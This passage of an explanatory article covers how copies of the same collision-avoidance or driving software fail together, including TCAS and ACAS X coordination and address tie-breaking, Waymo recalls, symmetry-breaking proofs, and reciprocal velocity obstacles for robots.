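# When every vehicle runs the same software: failures among copies of one collision-avoidance or driving policy

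## What counts as a failure of many copies of one policy?

Airliners, drones and driverless cars carry software that chooses a manoeuvre when another vehicle comes too close. Increasingly, the other vehicle carries the same software. These encounters can go wrong even when nobody involved means any harm.

Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same height, 25 seconds from meeting. Each has a program on board that compares a climb with a descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance when the two pass. Because both aircraft are level, the options tie, and the program breaks ties by climbing. Each pilot takes five seconds to react, then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute for the remaining 20 seconds, gaining about 500 feet. That would be plenty of separation if the other aircraft had stayed level, but both aircraft run the same program on the same numbers, so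 both climb and are still at the same height when they meet.

That program has no bug of the usual sort. Climbing is a sound choice when the other aircraft, which aviation calls the intruder, is passive, but a terrible one when the intruder is running a copy of the same program. Real designs start from something like a passive intruder. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system on today's airliners projects the intruder's path at constant velocity, and how the designers of its successor optimised their table of manoeuvres against an intruder that accelerates at random. Neither calculation treats the intruder as running the same system. Both systems address this by sending a coordination message between the aircraft.

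### The vocabulary

Today's airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which has been in wide use since the mid-1990s. It works independently of air traffic control. TCAS queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their range and altitude, and divides range by closing speed to get the time left until closest approach. It can then issue two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready; the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) puts it between 20 and 48 seconds before closest approach. A resolution advisory, or RA, comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The pilot then has to fly it. An RA's direction, up or down, is called its sense. The successor to TCAS is ACAS X, which its designers optimised by computer.

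A policy is a fixed rule or program that turns what a vehicle observes into what it does next, such as the TCAS logic or a robotaxi's driving software. A copy is one vehicle's running instance of a policy that other vehicles also run. Different manufacturers' units can be copies, because the published standards specify the TCAS logic in pseudocode and the ACAS X logic in program code, so the units run the same rule. Copies may also run slightly different versions of a policy. When TCAS version 7.1 was introduced, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, expected units with versions 6.04a and 7.0 to keep flying alongside it. Units with different versions are copies for most purposes, but not in the few situations where the versions differ.

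An encounter is any meeting close enough that one vehicle's actions affect another's safety. It is homogeneous if every vehicle in it runs a copy of the same policy. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports simulated tests of ACAS X in homogeneous encounters, with identical systems on all the aircraft.

Actual collisions are too rare to be a useful measure (about one per 650 million flight hours for jet transports, by Katz and colleagues' figures). Engineers instead count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Probably fewer than one in ten NMACs would be a real collision. A system's risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so lower is better.

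Failures are correlated when several copies fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. If A and B are the failures of two copies, this means P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Suppose a policy mishandles one situation in a thousand. Two copies that fail independently will fail together once in a million situations. If the same feature of the situation makes both fail, they will fail together once in a thousand, and a safety calculation that multiplied the two probabilities underestimates the risk of joint failure by a factor of a thousand.

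Such a correlation often has a common cause, which is one fault, input or event that makes several copies fail at once. Nuclear engineers have worked with this idea for decades. *Item C-13*, an entry on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) list of generic problems, first covered identical components under near-identical conditions. It later added domino effects and sensors that serve both the control and the protection system. The NRC counts an event as common-cause only if two or more components fail close together in time, inside a defined boundary, through a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Copies of a policy already have a coupling mechanism, which is their shared code.

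Aviation had a fairly clean case in March 2025, when aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport received ten false RAs in one week and three crews broke off their landings. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), citing FAA briefings, blamed a counter-drone system that they said the Secret Service had run outside agreed radio limits. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed a somewhat different account at a Senate hearing, in which the Navy had been using the same radio band as TCAS. Flying ran the headline *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Whoever ran the equipment, interference from the ground disrupted TCAS units on several aircraft, and another TCAS unit would not have been a check on them.

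### Five ways for copies to fail

Not every failure of copies has a common cause in the nuclear engineers' sense. In the opening example nothing was broken and nothing interfered. So it helps to sort the failures by mechanism:

1. Copies make the same error on the same input. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same badly towed pickup truck a few minutes apart, because the software mispredicted the truck's motion, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).
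2. Copies mirror each other's choices. Both aircraft climb, or two cars reach a gap wide enough for one and both wait.
3. Copies make commitments that fit in pairs and clash in a larger group. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, three converging aircraft each received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate.
4. Copies overload something they all share. TCAS units send their queries on a single radio channel, 1030 MHz, which air traffic control's ground sensors also need, so every additional unit eats into capacity that the rest depend on.
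5. One actor departs from what the others assume of a copy. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed the air traffic controller against their RA, and two aircraft collided.

The towed truck is a borderline case. Either car would have hit it even if it had been the only Waymo in Arizona. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems fail when they interact, leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system on its own. By that test, the Phoenix collisions were an ordinary software error that happened twice. They still belong on the list because of the arithmetic above. The second car was no more likely than the first to read the truck correctly, whereas a different driver might have done so. When two copies with the same blind spot meet each other, neither is likely to make up for what the other misses.

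The overload entry is, for TCAS, more a limit that engineers design around than a record of accidents. They built the system for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, the densest traffic they expected over the following 20 years, and they keep the query rate low enough to spare the channel. (Streets are a shared resource too, and robotaxis have jammed them.)

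Überlingen counts as a failure of the policy, even though one crew disobeyed it, because the policy relies on the other aircraft behaving like a copy. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, an RA provides adequate separation only if the pilot responds as the logic expects and the other aircraft doesn't manoeuvre in a way that defeats the RA. At Überlingen, one aircraft followed its RA, but the other didn't behave as the policy assumed.

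Mirrored choices are probably the easiest of the five to miss. A failed component leaves evidence, such as a wrong prediction or a saturated channel, but two aircraft that both climb may each be working exactly to specification, and an engineer who examines them one at a time will find no fault in either. Real encounters also combine these mechanisms. Lee and colleagues found that the near mid-air collisions in their simulations rarely had a single cause.

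### No adversary

In the encounters described here, no actor gains from a crash, unlike attacks in which someone jams a radio or doctors a road sign to cause one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term miscoordination for cases where agents share a clear objective but fail to align their actions. The survey distinguishes miscoordination from conflict, where objectives only partly overlap. It treats two autonomous vehicles on one road as having objectives close enough to count as shared, because a collision would harm each of them far more than a risky overtaking could benefit it.

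Coordinating with agents that share your objective is in one respect harder than competing against an opponent. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can work it out without knowing anything about the opponent. Shared objectives come with no such guarantee, because there are usually several good solutions, and combining parts of different ones can fail. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right. Two aircraft on a collision course are safe if one climbs and the other descends, whichever does which, but not if both make the same choice. Planning for the worst case doesn't help either aircraft choose, because climbing and descending are equally bad if the other aircraft does the same.

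The survey predicts that miscoordination will decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and modelling each other, except in split-second decisions and in settings where communication takes too many resources. Much of collision avoidance falls under these exceptions.

The absence of an enemy also changes which events testers can attribute to the software. In an ordinary simulation of a driverless car, only that car is under test. If a scripted car swerves into its lane at the last moment, the tester can dismiss the crash as unavoidable. When every vehicle runs the same software, the swerve may be an output of the software under test, in which case it counts as a finding. The remaining causes are chance events, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn the pilot was going to make anyway. Lee and colleagues assign probabilities to these disturbances and search for the most likely path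 to a failure, rather than the worst one an opponent could devise.

The distinction is not exact. The false alerts in Washington came from outside the aircraft, though no one has shown hostile intent. An attacker would also benefit from a fleet of copies, since they all share the same weaknesses.

### What sameness buys

Identical software can still be a good idea despite these failures. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, engineers tried to build collision avoidance devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, these designs proved impractical, partly because two aircraft need to make complementary manoeuvres, which requires a reliable link between them. Shared rules make such a link useful because each unit can predict how the other will treat a message.

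Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond to their resolution advisories. Eight times eight is 64, so the second unit adds roughly as much protection as an independent safeguard would. Although this inference rests on two rounded numbers, it suggests that coordination makes up for most of what the copies lose by sharing their weaknesses. An FAA safety study estimated that there are less than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions with TCAS as without it. TCAS itself causes some of those that remain.

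*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a small experiment on what happens without a shared rule. The experimenters trained one language model (a version of GPT-3.5, long outdated) on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The set-up was bound to produce a clash, so the high failure rate mostly quantifies an obvious effect.

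Shared software also means that one repair can fix every vehicle. Waymo began sending out a fix nine days after the two collisions with the towed truck, and by 12 January 2024 the whole fleet had it. Human drivers do not all learn from an accident like that. Until the fix arrives, however, every car has the flaw. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that the US road safety regulator counted the defect in all of them. Any shortcoming in the June repair would also have been shared by every car, and five months later closed freeway lanes were a problem again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless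 vehicles for entering such lanes and for failing to stay stopped at a police officer's hand signal.

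## How do two identical collision-avoidance computers choose opposite manoeuvres?

Two TCAS units choose opposite manoeuvres because each sends the other a message that rules out one direction. If both have already picked the same direction, a fixed rule decides which must change.

### The calculation on one aircraft

If the two aircraft from the opening example are flying level and head-on at 8,000 feet, each at 250 knots, the gap between them closes at 500 knots. Both carry TCAS II, the airliner version; the simpler TCAS I gives only traffic advisories. Once the aircraft are fairly close, each unit queries the other's transponder every second and uses successive replies to estimate how fast the range is shrinking and how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. The estimate of vertical speed is rather noisy because altitudes are reported in steps of 25 or 100 feet.

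The unit then computes two times, both of which engineers call tau:

- range tau (seconds) = slant range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600
- vertical tau (seconds) = altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute) × 60

Slant range is the straight-line distance between the aircraft. Range tau approximates the time until closest approach, and vertical tau the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Both must fall below a threshold before the unit alerts the crew. According to the FAA's booklet, the thresholds at altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet are 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 seconds for a resolution advisory (RA). At a closing speed of 500 knots, the traffic advisory comes when the aircraft are about 5.6 nautical miles apart, and the RA at about 3.5.

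The tau formulas alone don't work when aircraft close slowly. If one aircraft approaches another at 20 knots, range tau is still 36 seconds when the gap is only 0.2 nautical miles, so TCAS would not issue an RA. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum range, which is 0.55 nautical miles for an RA in this altitude band. Vertical tau has a similar problem in our encounter, because two level aircraft have no vertical closing speed to divide by. TCAS instead uses a fixed altitude threshold of 600 feet. Our aircraft are at the same altitude, so they meet that condition and each unit declares the other aircraft a threat.

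The unit then chooses the sense of the manoeuvre, upward or downward. It projects the intruder's path to closest approach, models its own aircraft's response in each direction, and picks the sense that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. The model uses the five-second delay and the 1,500 feet per minute of the opening example, but includes a gradual acceleration, at a quarter of gravity, so the gain in 25 seconds is about 460 feet instead of 500.

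The one important exception is that TCAS avoids sending an aircraft through the intruder's altitude if it can. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above and descending at 840 feet per minute, so that it will be 50 feet below our present height at closest approach. Climbing would leave about 510 feet of separation, and descending only about 410. But climbing means crossing the intruder's altitude, and 410 feet is more than the 350 feet of separation TCAS requires at this altitude (called ALIM), so TCAS orders a descent. If the intruder were descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead, a descent would leave only about 260 feet, and TCAS would order the climb even though it crosses the intruder's altitude.

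Finally, TCAS selects, from the advisories with the chosen sense, the one that disturbs the flight least while still providing ALIM. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation was 400 feet and the sense was downward. Neither limiting the climb to 500 feet per minute nor forbidding it was enough, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute was, so TCAS did not need the 2,500 feet per minute descent. In our encounter, telling a level aircraft not to descend would add no separation. A climb at 1,500 feet per minute gives 460 feet against a requirement of 350, so the advisory is to climb if the sense is upward.

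After issuing an advisory, TCAS keeps checking the projected separation and can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. These later changes assume that the pilot reacts within two and a half seconds.

### A message and a number

Up to this point, neither unit has taken the other's advisory into account. When a unit selects a sense against an intruder that also has TCAS, it sends a coordination message that stops the other unit from choosing the same sense. The message travels over the Mode S data link, the digital radio link between the aircraft's transponders. For example, a unit that has chosen an upward sense sends "do not climb", which restricts the receiving unit to downward senses.

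One computer sends this instruction to the other, and no pilot hears it. The receiving unit still works out how strong its downward advisory needs to be. The units don't exchange their estimates of where each aircraft is and where it is going, so each relies on its own measurements. Asmar's MIT master's thesis, *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (2013), lists everything the units send each other to coordinate: a message that forbids a direction, a message that cancels it, and extra bits that the receiver uses to check that the message makes sense.

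Usually this is all the coordination the aircraft need. Their measurements and timing differ slightly, so one unit tends to declare a threat a little before the other. The first unit chooses by geometry and sends its message. The second finds the message waiting when its own turn comes, and takes the opposite sense. (From version 7.0 on, it can override the first unit's choice in some cases where that choice would cross altitudes.)

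Occasionally both units declare a threat at the same moment. Neither has received a message, so both choose by geometry and may choose the same sense. TCAS then uses the Mode S address, a unique 24-bit number that identifies each aircraft's transponder. The unit with the higher address reverses its choice, and the other keeps its own. Engineers call the aircraft with the lower address the master, and the other can be called the follower.

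The address also determines which unit may start a reversal if the geometry changes after the first advisories, for instance because one aircraft does not move as expected. Version 7.0 introduced reversals for pairs of TCAS aircraft, but only the master may start one. It sends its new sense to the follower, which then reverses as well. A pair can reverse only once per encounter, and not at all if the master's software is older than version 7.0. These restrictions stop the two units from repeatedly reversing against each other. However, version 7.0 often fails to reverse in time when one crew doesn't follow its advisory, as happened over Überlingen. Version 7.1 therefore monitors whether aircraft comply with their advisories.

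### The encounter second by second

Both units in our example now reach the 25-second threshold together and, as before, break the tie by climbing. A is the aircraft with the lower address, and we assume that the follower, B, takes one second to detect the clash and change its advisory.

| Seconds before meeting | Aircraft A (lower address) | Aircraft B (higher address) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
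| 25 | Selects Climb, sends "do not climb" | Selects Climb, sends "do not climb" |
| 24 | Keeps Climb | Finds that both have chosen upward, changes to Descend, sends "do not descend" |
| 20 | Pilot starts to climb | Pilot has not yet reacted |
| 19 | Climbing at 1,500 ft/min | Pilot starts to descend |
| 0 | 500 feet above the starting height | 475 feet below the starting height |

The aircraft pass 975 feet apart, or roughly 900 if we allow for the time they take to reach full vertical speed. In practice they would pass closer, because TCAS weakens both advisories about 11 seconds before they meet, when they are already 350 feet apart (ALIM). This keeps the aircraft from moving further than necessary from their assigned height. In version 7.1 the crews hear "Level off, level off".

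Without messages between the units, each would see the other aircraft climbing a few seconds into the manoeuvre and might reverse, but a copy with the same measurements would reverse at the same time.

### Why an arbitrary number works

A registration number is a more reliable way to decide who climbs than a rule based on the situation, such as "the higher aircraft climbs". That rule gives no answer when the aircraft are at the same height, which is when it is needed. It is also unreliable when they are nearly at the same height, because each unit works from its own noisy measurements. Each could calculate that its own aircraft is the higher one, and both would climb.

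The address avoids these problems. Neither unit has to estimate it, so the two can't disagree about which number is lower. It stays the same however the aircraft move, so the roles can't swap during an encounter. One address is always lower than the other, provided that no two transponders share an address. If each unit picked its role at random instead, the two would pick the same role half the time and have to pick again with only seconds left.

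The number has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to decide, so the master might be the one whose crew ignores its advisory. This hardly matters in the first tie, because either assignment works when both aircraft are level at the same height. It matters more once the aircraft are moving vertically and one assignment has become wrong.

### ACAS X reaches its advisories differently

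ACAS X replaces the tau and ALIM rules with a large table of penalties. The version Asmar used describes a situation with five numbers: the altitude difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until a potential near mid-air collision, and the advisory currently in force, including whether the pilot is following it. Dividing each of these into steps gives about 15 million situations, and the table holds a penalty for each advisory in each situation. The penalty is 0.65 for a near mid-air collision, 0.008 for a reversal, and much less for most alerts, so roughly 80 reversals weigh as much as one near mid-air collision.

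A computer fills in the table by dynamic programming. It starts from the moment of potential collision, where the penalties are obvious, and steps backwards in time. For each earlier situation, it works out where each advisory would probably lead and averages the penalties of those outcomes. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported that this took about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. In flight, the system uses its noisy measurements to estimate the probability of each possible situation. It uses those probabilities to average the penalties for each advisory, then selects the advisory with the lowest average penalty. It repeats this every second.

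The two computers still need to coordinate. In their simplified example of the method, Kochenderfer and colleagues break an exact tie between climbing and descending in favour of descending, so two copies would both descend. More fundamentally, the optimisation models only its own aircraft as having a pilot who follows advisories (after a random delay). The table is therefore not symmetric, and two copies can choose incompatible advisories even with perfect measurements.

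Each aircraft has its own noisy view of the encounter, so the number of possible pairs of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of time steps, which makes it infeasible to optimise both aircraft together exactly. Earlier MIT work tried a simplified joint model, but by Asmar's account it added complexity for little benefit and did worse than a simple scheme like that of TCAS. ACAS X also has to operate alongside TCAS for many years, so it uses the same messages and the same address rule. When a follower receives "do not climb", the software penalises every upward advisory heavily enough to rule it out, then picks the best-scoring advisory that remains.

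Some versions of ACAS X for drones can also order turns, and opposite turns are not always compatible. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example each to its own right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. The right choice is less clear when paths cross. According to Katz and colleagues, the drone version ACAS Xu looks up its horizontal message in a second optimised table.

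### What happens without the messages

Asmar measured how much the messages contribute by simulating about 1.3 million encounters between pairs of aircraft, generated from a statistical model of US radar data. The table gives risk ratios for an early version of ACAS X and for TCAS. The refined rules extend the basic address rule. For example, the master also chooses a manoeuvre compatible with the follower's advisory if the follower alerted first, and a unit that has received a message gives the other aircraft time to respond before changing its own advisory.

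| Pair of aircraft | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| ACAS X and an aircraft without any system | 1.5% |
| Two ACAS X, no coordination | 5.3% |
| Two ACAS X, basic address rule | 0.66% |
| Two ACAS X, refined rules | 0.19% |
| Two TCAS | 0.25% |
| ACAS X as master, TCAS as follower | 0.26% |
| TCAS as master, ACAS X as follower | 0.21% |

Removing coordination made near mid-air collisions almost 30 times as likely as under the refined rules. In around three-fifths of those that remained, the aircraft would have missed each other if neither had carried ACAS X. In the first two rows, two uncoordinated copies did more than three times worse than a single ACAS X facing an intruder with no collision-avoidance system. That factor is only approximate because the simulations in the first row used a separate set of encounters, but a gap that large suggests that adding a second copy without coordination is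 worse than leaving the intruder unequipped.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. A risk ratio of 0.25% means that two TCAS units cut the risk about 400-fold, far more than the 62-fold reduction that Katz and colleagues cite, presumably because the encounter models differ.

Mixed pairs of TCAS and ACAS X did about as well as pairs of TCAS, or slightly better, which is what a shared message format should achieve. Pairs of ACAS X had fewer near collisions in total than pairs of TCAS, but they caused almost twice as many that would not otherwise have happened. Asmar thought this might need further investigation.

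Copies can coordinate without messages by predicting each other's decisions, but this is a poor substitute for communication when their measurements differ slightly. Asmar also tested this approach, with a slightly reduced set of advisories. The master looked up its advisory as usual. The follower looked up what the master would do, from the master's point of view, and did the opposite. With perfect measurements this guarantees compatible first advisories, and the risk ratio fell from 5.6% to 0.86%. With realistic sensor noise, it fell only from 5.5% to 3.5%, because the follower was predicting the master's choice from measurements that the master didn't have. Ordinary coordination messages brought it down to 0.25% under the same noise.

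These experiments removed the messages for the whole encounter. Losing a single message should matter far less, since both units repeat their messages every second for as long as the RA lasts. In our worked encounter, each second before B changes to Descend reduces separation by about 25 feet, as long as B's pilot has not started to climb. After that the loss rises quickly, because B first has to undo its climb. Asmar wrote in 2013 that no two coordinated TCAS units were known to have issued incompatible advisories in actual operation.

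A pilot may not follow the advisory even when the link works perfectly. When the master's pilot did not respond at all, the risk ratio rose from 0.25% to 5.8% for TCAS and from 0.19% to 2.7% for ACAS X. When the follower's pilot did not respond, it was 4.0% for TCAS and 2.2% for ACAS X. An extra delay of just two seconds on one aircraft more than doubled the risk under either system.

This also limits how far the policy should assume that the other aircraft runs a cooperative copy. Asmar recomputed the ACAS X table with an intruder that runs ACAS X and responds to it, then repeated this with each new table, seven times in all. The resulting policy was about 6% safer when both aircraft had it and both pilots responded. It was 8% to 25% worse against intruders with no system, depending on how coarsely they reported their altitude, and it was also worse when the other pilot ignored the advisory.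 Asmar recommended keeping the original table, which assumes a passive intruder, and leaving coordination to the messages.

### How far ACAS X has spread by 2026

Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, but have not yet made it compulsory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has accepted it as an alternative to TCAS 7.1 since November 2022. ICAO's *AMENDMENT 91 TO ANNEX 10 VOLUME IV* (2022) cites simulations in which it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%, not far from the 27% that Asmar's early figures imply. FlightGlobal reported that European Union rules now let larger passenger aircraft carry either system.

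The US House of Representatives voted 396 to 10 in April 2026 for the ALERT Act, a response to the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington (DLA Piper, *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act*, 2026). Under the bill, airliners now required to carry TCAS would have to fly with ACAS Xa by the end of 2031, with two more years for upgrades if the technical standard changes, according to a House Transportation Committee summary (2026). Victims' families objected that the technologies the bill relies on were not ready for the market, according to FOD News' *House Passes ALERT Act 396-10*. In November, Senate negotiators announced a compromise with the House on equipment for civilian aircraft, but the military provisions were still open and the bill had yet to pass, according to Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). It is unclear whether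 the compromise includes the ACAS Xa requirement.

It is also unclear how many airliners already fly with ACAS Xa. A commentary on the International Federation of Airworthiness website says ACAS X has arrived in US airspace, but gives no fleet numbers. No mandate is in force and a retrofit deadline is still years away, so most encounters between airliners are probably still between two copies of TCAS.

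## Why do identical rules mirror, block or amplify one another?

TCAS units keep two aircraft from both climbing because they communicate by radio and each aircraft has a different number. Many drones, warehouse robots and cars have neither a radio link nor a distinguishing number when they meet. Vehicles following identical rules can then mirror each other's moves or block each other, and in a line they can slightly amplify each disturbance as they pass it on.

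### Why a tie doesn't end by itself

A deterministic policy always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose two copies start an encounter with the same contents in memory, and each observes another vehicle dead ahead, at its own height, closing at 500 knots. Both copies take the same action. If the two vehicles also respond alike, the copies' next observations match, so their next actions match too, and so on at every later step. A policy that can detect the symmetry and change its plan doesn't solve the problem, because both copies will make the same change at the same time.

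Computer scientists know this problem from networks of identical processors. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that no single deterministic program can reliably pick one leader in a ring of identical processors of arbitrary size. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* retells the argument for a ring of four. Opposite processors are always in the same state, so if one becomes the leader, the other does too. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives the general proof by induction, starting from a network where all processors are in the same state and all links carry the same messages.

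Processors in Angluin's model can exchange any number of messages and still remain tied, because two copies in a perfect tie send the same message at the same moment. A radio link alone therefore doesn't determine which aircraft climbs. TCAS can break the tie over its link only because the aircraft have different addresses.

Gerlach and von der Gracht (2025), in *Analyzing Symmetries of Swarms of Mobile Robots Using Equivariant Dynamical Systems*, studied robots that move in step on a plane and have no memory, names or messages. They proved that whatever rule the robots share, their arrangement can gain symmetries as they move but never lose one. The most symmetric arrangement has every robot on the same spot, which for vehicles means they have all collided.

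Real vehicles are never in perfectly symmetric positions, and small differences often keep them from locking up. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes simulations in which 16 robots running the same deterministic policy all got through a narrow central passage. The paper attributes the absence of deadlock to microscopic differences in the robots' initial paths. However, the mean rate of collisions between robots reached 34.57% under one of the controllers.

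Chance differences between vehicles are less dependable when the software rounds its inputs. TCAS uses rounded altitudes, so a small height difference between two aircraft can disappear before the calculation starts.

### Why both can turn right but not both climb

When the two aircraft fly head-on at the same height, rotating the scene half a turn about a vertical line midway between them puts each aircraft where the other was, pointing the way the other pointed. Two copies can't break this symmetry, but they can still pass safely. If each moves 300 feet to its own right, the eastbound aircraft goes south and the westbound one goes north, so they pass 600 feet apart with the symmetry intact.

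The half turn doesn't change either aircraft's height, however, so while the symmetry lasts the two stay level with each other, whatever sequence of climbs and descents they fly. No vertical manoeuvre can separate them until something makes the copies act differently.

Turning right also requires the vehicles to agree on which side is right. Gerlach and von der Gracht treat this as an extra assumption about the robots. Without it, the scene has a further symmetry, because reflecting it in a vertical mirror along the line of flight leaves each aircraft unchanged. A deterministic policy with no built-in preference for left or right cannot steer a vehicle off that line, so a ground vehicle can only slow down, stop, back up or collide.

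Rules based on left and right can also fail. "Give way to the vehicle on your right" works when two cars reach a crossing at right angles, because only one of them has the other on its right. If four cars arrive together from all four sides, each has another on its right, and they all wait. The scene looks the same after a quarter turn, so no rule based only on left and right can give one car priority over the others.

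### Numbers, priorities and coin tosses

Designers can break a tie with identity numbers, priority rules or randomness. Identity numbers are the simplest. Itai and Rodeh note that if every processor has a unique number, the processor with the highest can serve as leader, much as TCAS uses the lower address. Vehicles must be able to learn each other's numbers, which is easy with a data link but hard with only a camera.

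A priority rule uses something the vehicles can observe, such as who arrived first or who is on the right. The vehicles don't need to exchange messages, but the rule fails when the observation is a tie, as when two robots arrive together under first come, first served. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of robots in tight spaces such as doorways, reports that a right-hand rule resolves deadlocks but can treat some robots unfairly and send them on less efficient routes.

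Randomness needs neither numbers nor a suitable geometry. Suppose that two tied copies each toss a coin, heads for up and tails for down, and toss again if they match. They differ half the time. If E is the average number of rounds, they always use one round and then, half the time, are back where they started:

- E = 1 + E/2, so E = 2

Itai and Rodeh's formula for rings gives the same answer for two processors, and rises only to about 2.44 for very large rings.

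Some pairs take much longer than average to settle, since one pair in 2^k is still tied after k rounds. How much this matters depends on how long a round takes. Suppose the two computers can exchange their tosses by radio once a second, starting 25 seconds before the aircraft meet, and instruct the pilots only once they have settled on opposite directions. With the five-second reaction and the climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute from the earlier example, a pair that settles in the first round passes 1,000 feet apart. Each extra round reduces each aircraft's climb or descent by 25 feet, so the average pair, which needs one extra round, passes 950 feet apart. The separation falls below 100 feet only if the first 19 rounds all end in ties, which happens to about one tied pair in 524,000.

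Without a link, each copy has to act on its choice in flight and watch what the other aircraft does. If a round takes eight seconds, only three fit into the 25 seconds, and one pair in eight is still tied after the third. Coin tosses are a reasonable method when rounds are short compared with the time left, which makes them a poor choice for aircraft that can only watch each other. Robots that can stop and wait usually have time for a few more tosses.

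The coin tosses must also be independent, as Itai and Rodeh assume. Software usually produces "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. Two copies with the same starting value will get the same sequence of tosses, so the tosses won't break the tie.

### Avoiding each other by halves

Robots that steer around moving obstacles often use velocity obstacles. The velocity obstacle of robot B for robot A is the set of velocities that would make A hit B if B kept its present velocity. To test a velocity, A subtracts B's velocity from it and draws a ray from its own position in the resulting direction. If the robots are round, they will collide if the ray hits a disc around B whose radius is the sum of their radii. On a diagram of velocities, the velocity obstacle is a cone with its tip at B's velocity. A picks the velocity outside the cone that leads most directly to its goal.

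This works well if B is passive. If B runs a copy, the two oscillate, as van den Berg, Lin and Manocha show in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*. Suppose two robots, each one metre across and moving at 1 metre per second, approach head-on from about five metres apart. To miss each other, they need a relative sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second. In the first cycle, each makes the whole correction by veering right at 0.4, so their relative sideways speed is 0.8, twice what they need. In the second cycle, each finds that the other is moving out of the way, so going straight looks safe again. Both go straight, which puts them back on a collision course, and in the third cycle they both veer again.

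The robots oscillate because each calculates its move as if the other would not respond. This happens even if their initial choices of side would let them pass. People who meet in a corridor sometimes step from side to side in a similar way, but they do so because they can't agree on which side to pass.

In Van den Berg and colleagues' remedy, the reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO), each robot makes half the correction and assumes the other will make the other half. Robot A averages its current velocity, v(A), with a velocity outside B's cone-shaped velocity obstacle, so a new velocity v′ is allowed if 2v′ − v(A) lies outside that cone. This moves the tip of the cone from B's velocity to the average of the two robots' velocities.

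In the example, each robot now veers at 0.2 metres per second, which together gives exactly the 0.4 they need. The two corrections are equal and opposite, so the average velocity and the cone stay the same. The old straight-ahead velocity is still inside the cone, so neither robot returns to it.

Van den Berg and colleagues also proved that the robots will pass on compatible sides if each picks the allowed velocity nearest to its current one. If A's nearest allowed velocity differs from its current one by u, B's differs by −u. In an exact head-on meeting, left and right are equally near, so the robots still need a tie-breaking rule. "Go right" works, but "go north" would send them both the same way.

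Taking half the correction is safe only if the other robot takes the other half. Against a passive robot, the rule produces 0.2 in the first cycle, then 0.3, then 0.35, approaching the required 0.4 while the gap between the robots shrinks and the requirement grows. The lag may not matter much if cycles are short. Van den Berg and colleagues use ordinary velocity obstacles for passive objects, so the software must distinguish copies from other objects around it.

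A later version, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), also divides the correction equally but replaces each cone with a single straight boundary. The robot can then find its best velocity by linear programming, a fast standard method. ORCA guarantees no collisions for a limited time ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the robots will reach their destinations.

### Safe and stuck

A deadlock occurs when robots stop short of their goals and stay there, often because they are obeying every safety rule.

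Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed a common type of controller that works in two layers. One layer proposes a velocity towards the goal, proportional to the distance left. The other changes this proposal as little as possible while keeping the robots a safe distance D apart. For two robots at distance d, it limits the speed at which each may approach the other to

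- γ × (d² − D²) ÷ (4d)

where γ is a constant that sets how boldly the robots may approach. Again, each robot gets half of the joint allowance. The limit falls to zero as d falls to D.

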